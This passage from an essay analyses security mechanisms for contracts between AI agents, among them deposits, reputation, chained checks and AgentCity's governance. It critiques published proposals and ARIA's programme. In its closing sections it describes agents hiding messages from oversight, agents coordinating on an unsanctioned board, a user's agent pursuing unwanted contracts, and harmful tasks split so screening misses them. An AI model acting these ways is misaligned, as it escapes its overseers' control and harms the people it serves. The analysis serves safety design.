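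Some proposals would make the agent a party to the contract. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) claims that its contracts, which link code to ordinary law, give agents "a form of 'legal personhood'" in business. But a protocol cannot create legal personhood, and the other party could collect nothing from an agent without assets. Punishing the agent would not achieve much either, because users typically create language-model agents for one task and then discard them, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out.

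The legal registry that Blycha and colleagues propose is more practical, because it would help a cheated buyer find the person or company responsible for an agent. If legislators did let agents contract in their own names, they would have to require each agent to hold enough money to pay its debts. Otherwise, a principal could give an agent $10, let it take on $10,000 of obligations, and lose only the $10 if the deals went badly.

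## What goes wrong when these mechanisms are built into one system?

The labelling buyer can combine several mechanisms. Its agent could sign the order, look up the supplier's ratings, hold the $10 in a smart contract, check ten documents and name a panel for disputes. One mechanism can work where another fails. A deposit still deters a supplier that is about to leave the market and no longer cares about its ratings. But combining mechanisms can also cause failures that none of them would have alone.

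### Three designs

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework that matches the checks to the task. The choice depends mainly on how easy the result is to check and whether its effects can be undone. For example, an agent can redo an email only until it sends it. The buyer can inspect the result, hire an auditor, ask for a cryptographic proof, or have several agents do the work and reward those whose answers match the majority.

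If nobody can check a task's result precisely, the agent splits the task into smaller ones until somebody can check each one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition". The payment stays in escrow, and a buyer who challenges the work must post a bond matching the supplier's deposit. Short, safe and unimportant tasks can skip most of this, because the checks would cost more than the task is worth.

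Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six grounds for trusting an agent: credentials, the agent's description of itself, proofs, deposits, reputation, and technical limits on what it can do. They conclude that none is enough alone and recommend four levels of protection:

- **T0** covers public queries and drafts. Self-descriptions and any available credentials are enough.
- **T1** covers small, reversible payments. The agent needs a signed order, a small refundable deposit and a minimum reputation.
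- **T2** covers actions with serious consequences. It requires proofs, hardware attestations or approval by several validators, and a deposit or insurance that reflects the worst possible loss.
- **T3** covers matters of life and death. It adds human approval, duplicate agents and limits that nobody can override.

The buyer has to choose the level by the possible harm, not by the price. A $10 labelling job looks like T1 by price, but if the documents are medical records, a refund will not undo a leak.

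AgentCity is more ambitious. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, divide power among agents that make rules, software that carries them out and people who judge. A project would run roughly as follows:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal for dividing up the work.
2. The agents debate it and rank the alternatives. At least 60% have to vote.
3. Software checks the winning proposal against rules that people wrote and agents cannot change. A "Codifier" agent then turns it into a smart contract.
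4. Suppliers bid, and software scores them on reputation, suitability and price.
5. The winner does the work and commits to a fingerprint of its activity log before anyone assesses the result.
6. Software looks for unusual behaviour and checks the output. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work.
7. A panel of people handles suspected violations. It can freeze an agent and fine the person who owns it.

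This procedure suits a large shared project better than a $10 job.

None of the three designs has much evidence behind it. The first two are proposals without experiments. Ruan and Zhang describe an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents in their abstract, but their April 2026 text reports no results from it. They had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which they say showed that the experiment was feasible.

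The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four conditions, from no rules to the complete system. At round 100, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and declare a finished part of the project defective. This would be a demanding test, but a program with fixed rules would stand in for the human judges and would be more consistent than real people. Ruan and Zhang also have an interest in the outcome because they work for the NetX Foundation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) presents a wider version of the design that uses NetX's own digital token.

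### Who checks the last checker?

Suppose the buyer's agent gives the job to a broker, the broker hires Acme Labelling, Acme sends the Italian documents to a specialist, and the specialist rents a model from another company. If the check on each of these four delegations is reliable 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole chain is sound only

0.95⁴ = 0.81

or 81% of the time. For the chain to reach 95%, each check would have to be 98.7% reliable. A second, independent check at every link would raise the total to 99%, but only to 90% if the second check repeated half of the first one's mistakes.

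Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the agent it hired and sign a statement about the result. Each agent passes its statement up the chain with the work, so the buyer's agent checks the broker and reads the broker's statement about Acme. A trusted third party certifies that the broker is competent to check. But the certificate does not show that the broker checked this job, and a broker that signs without checking produces the same valid signature as a careful one.

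Another proposal is "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. If the broker accepts, the buyer has to judge only the broker. But if 19% of jobs fail and each failure costs the broker a $10 refund, the broker has to charge about $1.85 per job to cover this risk. The broker also needs enough money to pay the refunds, so the buyer may want a deposit.

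The buyer can avoid much of the problem by testing the final result. If the buyer includes 50 documents with known labels, it can measure accuracy regardless of how many agents handled the work. This test would not reveal whether the specialist had kept copies, though, so the buyer would still depend on the chain for confidentiality.

In AgentCity, the chain ends with the panel of people. But four types of "clerk" agent register identities, run the debates, inspect the process and write the contracts. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy and leave dishonest ones to later research.

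### When one fault disables several safeguards

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of frauds would together miss one in 1,000 if they failed independently. But if all three depend on one service that is down 2% of the time, they will miss at least one in 50. The service could be a language model, a cloud company or a registry of credentials, and the buyer may not know that the safeguards share it.

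Safeguards can also trigger one another. Tomašev and colleagues recommend cancelling an agent's permissions throughout the chain as soon as its reputation drops sharply. This is a sensible precaution against a stolen key. But suppose the reputation is the plain average from ERC-8004, and Acme has 100 jobs in progress with a $76 deposit on each. A competitor could ruin Acme's average with one extreme rating, which would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base. Acme would then lose access to the documents and miss its deadlines. If the contracts treated a missed deadline as a breach, Acme would lose $7,600 in deposits even though it had done nothing wrong.

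All 100 buyers would then look for another supplier at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues think one failure could lead to a wave of reassignments, and suggest waiting periods, slower changes in reputation and higher fees for repeated reassignment. Slower reputation changes would protect Acme from the false rating but would also give a thief with Acme's key more time. It would be better to immediately stop Acme from taking new jobs, and leave its current jobs and deposits alone until somebody has investigated.

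The damage could spread beyond the agents' market. The earlier *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. The paper suggests keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy, perhaps with their own currency. But a completely separate market would be useless, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want. The degree of separation also depends on everyone's choices, so no single company or buyer can set it.

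Using a different supplier for each safeguard should help, and Ruan and Zhang want agents to run on models from several companies. But models from different companies still share many mistakes, and three checkers that use different models may all run in one company's data centre.

A buyer could ask each checker which model, cloud company and registry it relied on, and count checkers with the same answers as one. But the buyer could do little about the shared dependencies it found. It cannot, for example, make a public registry keep a backup. Reid and colleagues conclude that the controls move further out of a single organisation's reach as agents go from internal systems to shared platforms and then to the open internet.

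### Every check passes and the result is wrong

Suppose the buyer wants to cancel every contract that is about to renew. Its agent splits the job into three checkable parts. One supplier labels the documents, another extracts a date from each contract, and a third sends the cancellation letters. The labels are right, every date appears in its document, and the third supplier has receipts for all the letters. But the second supplier extracted signing dates instead of renewal dates, so the letters cancel the wrong contracts.

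Contract-first decomposition can therefore create false confidence, because the whole can be wrong even when every part is correct. A cryptographic proof would not help if it showed only that the agreed program had extracted the dates. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment", and that an agent can correctly prove it carried out a harmful policy. An agent could also prove only the actions that make it look good.

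AgentCity has a similar weakness where a proposal becomes a smart contract. The agents might vote to pay for a batch if 95% of the labels are correct, and the Codifier might write a contract that pays if 95% of the documents have labels. The final check compares the numbers in the two versions, so it could approve the contract because 95 appears in both.

Ruan and Zhang claim that their system makes unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable". But the automatic check covers the budget, the separation of powers, whether suppliers have the required abilities, and whether the steps fit together. A project to write thousands of fake product reviews might satisfy all four.

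Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests and to ask a person before doing anything irreversible. In the example, the agent could show the buyer a few letters next to the sentences containing the dates, and the buyer would probably notice the mistake. Asking for approval of every letter would work less well, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. The buyer would then take the blame for approving letters they had not read.

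### Records that reveal too much

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, a satisfied buyer signs a credential naming the supplier, the task, the date and the specification. The supplier adds it to a permanent record and shows it to future customers. Suppose a law firm's agent hires Acme to sort the documents for a confidential merger. If the credential is public, a stock trader could see that the firm bought a large, urgent batch of work on company contracts and guess that a takeover is coming, even though the documents never leaked.

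Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity would reveal even more, because it records on a public ledger which services work on which tasks, so that any owner can reconstruct how a project fits together. A competitor could use the same records to learn who supplies whom.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, computation on encrypted data, or a trusted service that reports on progress without revealing names. The cryptographic methods require a lot of computation, and the amount and time of a payment may reveal the merger even if the credential hides everything else. A trusted service requires less computation but learns the secrets of all its customers.

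Hiding the details also makes the record less useful. Another law firm would want to know that Acme had sorted merger documents successfully, and it could not learn that from a credential for "a job". Acme could keep detailed credentials private and show them only to serious customers. But it would then show only the good ones, so the public record would still need at least a count of all its jobs and failures.

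### How long should a bad record last?

Some bad ratings are mistakes. A buyer might report 200 wrong labels and discover a month later that its own software had shifted the file by one row. The buyer can add a correction to the ledger but cannot remove the complaint, and other agents may read the complaint without the correction. A supplier that has fixed a real fault faces a similar problem.

Hu and Rong recommend giving old ratings less weight and reassessing an agent when its model or owner changes. If each new rating reduces the weight of earlier ones by 10%, a bad rating has about 12% of its original weight after 20 more ratings. But anyone can still find it on the ledger and refuse to hire the supplier. Keeping only a fingerprint on the ledger, as Kroehl proposes for personal data, would allow complaints to be deleted, but whoever stored them could also delete them for a friend.

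The labelling deal suggests that punishment does not have to be permanent. At d = 0.9, a supplier's honest trade is worth $10. If it cheats for $5 and then loses its next six jobs, its total is

5 + 0.9⁷ × 10 = $9.78

so it does better by staying honest. If buyers detect only half of all frauds, the supplier has to lose 21 jobs. A market could therefore forgive a cheat after a fixed period and still deter fraud, provided that the cheat could not return earlier under a new name.

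### An advantage for the rich and the established

Hu and Rong want deposits for high-stakes work to reflect the worst possible loss, and acknowledge that large deposits favour agents with money. If one wrong label could cost the buyer $2,000, Acme would need to deposit $2,000 for a job that earns it $1.

Large deposits favor rich suppliers. Suggested remedies include smaller deposits for less important work, and insurance pools. But an insurer has to estimate how likely a supplier is to fail, and will probably charge a newcomer more than a supplier with a long record. Insurance would therefore shift the advantage from rich suppliers to established ones.

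Where checks are cheap, frequent checking is a better solution. Tomašev and colleagues give an example of a bid for a $5 job with a 50-cent bond. The same 10% rate would make the bond on the labelling job $1, which most suppliers could afford. To deter the $4 fraud with that bond, the buyer would have to check at least 80% of jobs, but at 9 cents a check this would cost only about 7 cents per job.

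Histories can shut out newcomers as effectively as deposits. In AgentCity, a bid's score is

0.6 × reputation × suitability + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

and every new agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. Suppose an established supplier with a reputation of 0.9 bids the full $10, and both suppliers are perfectly suited to the job. The newcomer has to bid less than $4 to win, although the work costs it $9.

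Ruan and Zhang limit the share of work one supplier can win, but with 15 suppliers the limit is about 63%, so one supplier could still take most of the work. They also pay agents with the highest reputations up to 25% extra. Reserving some small jobs for newcomers would help more, though buyers whose jobs go to newcomers would take on some risk.

Buyers may be unequal too. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. The 2026 framework adds the concern that safety could become something only richer users can afford, while poorer users rely on unchecked work. It proposes a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. Requiring a 9-cent sample would add about 1% to the price of the labelling job, but requiring secure hardware would add 18%, and some buyers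 might then give up on the service.

### Who can change the rules?

Someone has to be able to repair a system like AgentCity. Under the default settings, its treasury would receive about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so Ruan and Zhang expect people to adjust the settings. Agents cannot change the basic rules, but the panel of human judges can.

This gives the panel a lot of power. Suppose its members secretly own shares in the established supplier and raise the weight on reputation from 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 0.2 for price. The established supplier would then score 0.72 with a bid of $10, while the newcomer would score only 0.60 even if it offered to work for free.

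Ruan and Zhang bar judges whose blockchain addresses are linked to a participating agent, but a judge could hide an interest behind another address. They also require each judge on a panel of seven to deposit a seventh of the project's value. A two-thirds majority takes five judges, so they estimate the cost of a bribe at five deposits, or 71% of the project's value, which they consider enough to make bribery irrational. But somebody who could steal the whole project would still gain 29% of its value after paying the bribe.

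The bribe might also cost much less, because confiscating a judge's deposit takes five votes out of seven. If five judges had taken bribes, the two honest ones could not punish them. A separate watchdog in the design would then have to stop the corrupt majority. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that if the judges and most of the agents are corrupt, the system has no remaining defence.

Preventing anyone from changing the rules would be worse, because nobody could fix a bug like the one in The DAO. A waiting period before each change takes effect would be a compromise, since Acme could learn of the new bidding formula in advance, finish its jobs and leave. An emergency repair could not wait that long, so the panel would need a power to act immediately, which should be limited to something like freezing payments for a few days.

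### ARIA's bet

A system's inventors will probably miss some of these failures in their own experiments, so attacks by outsiders are a better test. ARIA plans to organise such attacks through its Scaling Trust programme. The programme's February 2026 thesis distinguishes alignment (an agent faithfully represents its user's wishes) from coordination (an agent can deal safely with agents that have other aims). ARIA is betting that researchers can make progress on coordination separately from alignment, even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

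ARIA wants agents to make contracts quickly, cheaply and without intermediaries. An agent would work out its user's security requirements, negotiate with the other side, choose or design a protocol, and report back with evidence the user can check. In one of ARIA's examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents for the vehicle's pollution on their street, in amounts too small for people to negotiate over.

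In another example, a lender proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history. This is difficult because secure hardware might prove that one program had erased its copy, but not that nobody had photographed the screen.

The programme's three tracks are open-source tools, fundamental research, and the Arena. In the Arena, a physical space in the UK, agents will run small businesses that operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the most successful businesses, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The prize fund is several million pounds.

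There are no results yet. As of December 2026, ARIA had published an initial specification and was still accepting applications for the other two tracks. It is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and plans to open it in early 2027.

The Arena should be a harder test than a simulation, because the attackers will be people who can combine a false rating, a fake customer and a manipulated agent in ways the designers did not foresee. It may still understate the danger, because teams competing for a prize have less to gain than thieves in a large market and may avoid attacks that would get them disqualified.

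### Secure contracts for harmful purposes

The word "misaligned" can describe a supplier's agent that tries to cheat the buyer, or a buyer's agent that does not follow the buyer's wishes. Deposits and proofs can protect the buyer from the supplier's agent, but the buyer's own agent can still make a secure contract that the buyer never wanted and carry it out perfectly. ARIA's thesis asks how to avoid losing control when an agent has the wrong goal, but a better contract with the other side does not solve that problem.

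A more serious objection is that the same tools would serve people and agents with harmful aims. Suppose a thief's agent wants to sell 10,000 stolen card numbers. The buyer suspects that the numbers are fake, and the thief suspects that the buyer won't pay. Today this distrust gives the victims some protection, which a smart contract would remove if it released the money on proof that the numbers were genuine. ARIA's list of ways agents could interact also includes hiding the true nature of their messages from oversight.

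Harmful agents may not need such contracts. The OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board in 2026 coordinated without them, but they all came from one company. Strangers have more reason to distrust one another, so secure contracts would probably help them more. Honest strangers would benefit too, and would probably far outnumber harmful ones, but a few harmful deals could do a lot of damage.

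Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents screen the tasks they receive and refuse harmful ones, but they admit that a customer can split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. A stalker's agent could hide its purpose from its suppliers by paying one to sort photographs by street, another to find the pictures that show the same red coat, and a third to arrange a list of times and places into a timetable.

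AgentCity could help the authorities afterwards, because it links every agent to a person. But Ruan and Zhang note that an owner willing to lose money can continue until somebody detects the harm. The harm would be harder to detect if the contracts used the encryption that protects the law firm's merger. A court could order the suppliers to reveal their records, but only after somebody noticed that the three jobs were connected.
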